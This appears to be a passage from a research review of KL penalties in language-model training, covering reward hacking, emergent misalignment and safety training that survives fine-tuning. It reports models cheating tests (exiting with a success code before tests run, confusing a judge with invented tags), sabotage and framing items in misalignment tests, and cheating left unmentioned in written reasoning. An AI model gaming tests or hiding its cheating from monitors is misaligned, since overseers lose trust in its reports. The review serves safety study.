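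The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in June 2026 that it was not public knowledge whether frontier developers use KL penalties. Accounts of published recipes also conflict. UK AISI lists DeepSeek and Kimi among the open developers that use a reverse-KL penalty or something equivalent, but Lambert reports that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. UK AISI and Lambert may be referring to different Kimi models, since Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi paper as keeping the penalty for stability.

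The argument for dropping the penalty assumes that the reward is reliable. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, which is plausible when a program compares an answer with the correct number. But a coding agent is often rewarded only for passing certain tests, and it can pass tests dishonestly.

### Does the penalty reduce reward hacking?

It can when the hack looks very different from normal answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the rule's correctness check with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models really solved.

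| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, models learned to confuse the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model almost stopped solving problems. The KL penalty prevented that collapse but did not make up for the poor judge, since the same model with the same penalty solved more problems, 72%, when a rule gave the reward instead. Where the reward was reliable, the penalty reduced the share of problems the smaller model solved by eight percentage points.

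Ackermann and colleagues propose an alternative, *gradient regularisation*, which penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights. They argue that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model loses most of the reward, and that the reward is more accurate in flatter regions. The method did best in all four columns, although the results for the larger model come from one run each. It does nothing to keep the policy near the base model, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could even favour a broad, flat mistake.

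*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that when a hack and an honest solution earn exactly the same reward, their odds relative to each other stay what they were under the base model, whatever the KL penalty's coefficient β. Suppose that on a hard programming problem the base model writes an honest solution once in 1,000 attempts and cheats the tests once in 100. As training makes passing the tests nearly certain, about 91% of the passing answers will be cheats, whether the penalty is strong or weak. The share of cheats across many problems can still change, because training raises the number of passing answers more on some problems than on others. In the paper's environment, this effect alone raised the overall share by 5.7 percentage points.

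Experiments with coding models are consistent with this. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its production training environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. Its training system is private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used programming problems too hard for the models to solve often, in an environment with three loopholes, one of which was to exit the program with a success code before the tests ran. They described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them.

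Four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, all learned to cheat at most of the penalty weights used in training (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). In a wider set of runs on one model, cheating emerged faster when β was lower. Theory predicts little protection at these values. Passing the tests was worth 4 points, so at β = 0.02 the reward could outweigh a divergence of 200 nats, though this is only a rough guide because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers. A model that has just read a description of the loopholes needs to diverge far less than that to start using them.

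The penalty's effect on wider misalignment was mixed. Golechha and colleagues' overall misalignment score combines several tests, such as whether the model would sabotage a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In a separate comparison, with vaguer hints about the loopholes, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% at β = 0.1. Each score comes from a single run, and misalignment varied considerably between runs. UK AISI's follow-up in June found that models trained with the penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and this side effect held up over several runs.

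Correcting the reward can work better than strengthening the penalty. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies models that learn to satisfy checkable instructions, such as a word limit, at the expense of the answer's quality. Its baseline was trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.001 and still hacked the reward. At that strength, a reward advantage of 0.014 is enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million to one half. The paper's method, which calibrates the reward against the base model, largely preserved quality even with β set to zero. Removing the penalty also saved one base-model computation per response.

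### Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that a KL penalty helps comes from experiments with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. This worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the training data may look harmless.

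Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company could build into training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. One defence, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, measured how far the model diverged from the original on the same training examples. After training, they asked 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, sampled many replies, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them.

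They also tested *Interleaving++*, which mixes 5% ordinary, helpful examples into the training data. These are examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign a much lower probability than the aligned model does. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies to questions unrelated to the training domain and to questions within it.

| Training field | Unrelated: no defence | Unrelated: KL | Unrelated: Interleaving++ | Same field: no defence | Same field: KL | Same field: Interleaving++ |
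|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut misalignment on unrelated questions by about 90% in every field. The program computed the penalty only on the training examples, so its effect on unrelated questions must have come from generalisation. This is good evidence that such generalisation can be strong. Even with the penalty, the rates of misaligned replies were 5 to 28 times higher than the original model's rate of 0.08%, though the 0.08% figure probably rests on very few replies.

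The penalty also weakened the narrow behaviour in the training examples by 31% to 62%, and this test treats that behaviour as what the customer asked for. Kaczér and colleagues created an arithmetic task in which the symbols for operations swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the swapped versions, while the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0% or 1%, no better than before training. The base model gives the right answers in this task a very low probability, and the penalty discourages departures from the base model whether they are useful or harmful.

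The penalty interfered less with learning on more realistic tasks. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with one. On questions about texts in Faroese, the model trained with the penalty did slightly better than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with Interleaving++ learned all of these tasks about as well as models trained normally, where the team tested it, and the team considers it the best defence overall. Most of the team's figures come from single runs.

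The protection may also last only as long as the penalty does. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others, which found that a model becomes broadly misaligned more easily than narrowly misaligned, because the broad solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty can keep the misalignment narrow, but it spreads again after a little further training without the penalty.

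This is a concern for methods that relax the penalty during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that starts strong and decays, to stop a model from picking up another model's traits through seemingly unrelated data. The decay is meant to let the model learn the task later in training, and the paper studies the trade-off between the penalty's timing and its strength.

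Emergent misalignment is hard to measure reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced it, but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, but it returned once the researchers had evened out the lengths of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same replies are scored with a different judge or threshold. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated some of their judging with GPT-4o, the absolute scores changed but the defences kept the same ranking.

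All these experiments on reward hacking and misalignment measure common failures. The lowest rates are a few in 10,000, and many are above 1%. None of the experiments could detect an action's rate rising from one in a million to one in 10,000. A 90% reduction in common misbehaviour makes it somewhat more likely that the penalty also restrains rare misbehaviour of the same kind, but nobody has measured that.

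### Safety training that survives later fine-tuning

A developer who releases a model's weights can't make later users apply a KL penalty. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore move the precaution to the original safety training. Their method, FRPO, assumes that somebody will later fine-tune the model into an unknown policy Q whose average KL from it is at most ρ. It trains the model so that even the worst such Q keeps a high safety reward. That worst case has an exact formula:

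$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\text{trained})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[r] \;=\; \max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound again, with low reward in place of harm and λ in place of 1/λ. FRPO tunes λ and maximises the first term minus the usual KL penalty. A small λ gives bad responses much more weight than a plain average does, while a very large λ reduces the method to GRPO. At intermediate values, FRPO approximately maximises the average reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance, so a reliably safe model scores higher than one that is usually excellent and sometimes terrible.

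To see how far fine-tuning normally moves a model, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned several safety-trained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on GSM8K at many settings. Safety fell as the KL grew. Most runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, and general helpfulness collapsed around that point, so they used 0.3 as the main KL budget for their tests. FRPO models kept their safety behaviour much better than the alternatives after fine-tuning on instruction-following and mathematics. FRPO also protects ordinary skills. When they trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them to write code, the FRPO version kept 22% higher accuracy on mathematics than the GRPO version.

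The worst-case formula overstates how much protection a model can have at that distance. Over a response of 200 tokens, 0.3 nats per token add up to 60 nats, and a policy within 60 nats of the original model can do in every response something that the original does once in 10²⁶ responses. FRPO can protect against customers who accidentally damage the model's safety while fine-tuning for another purpose, but someone who sets out to remove the safeguards can find a policy without them within the same distance.

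FRPO also misses rare failures, for the same reason the penalty does. Suppose a safe response earns 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and λ is 0.1. An unsafe response with a probability of one in a million lowers the exact objective by 0.0022, about 2,200 times as much as it lowers the average reward. But the algorithm estimates the objective from a small group of sampled responses to each prompt, and almost none of those groups will contain the unsafe one.
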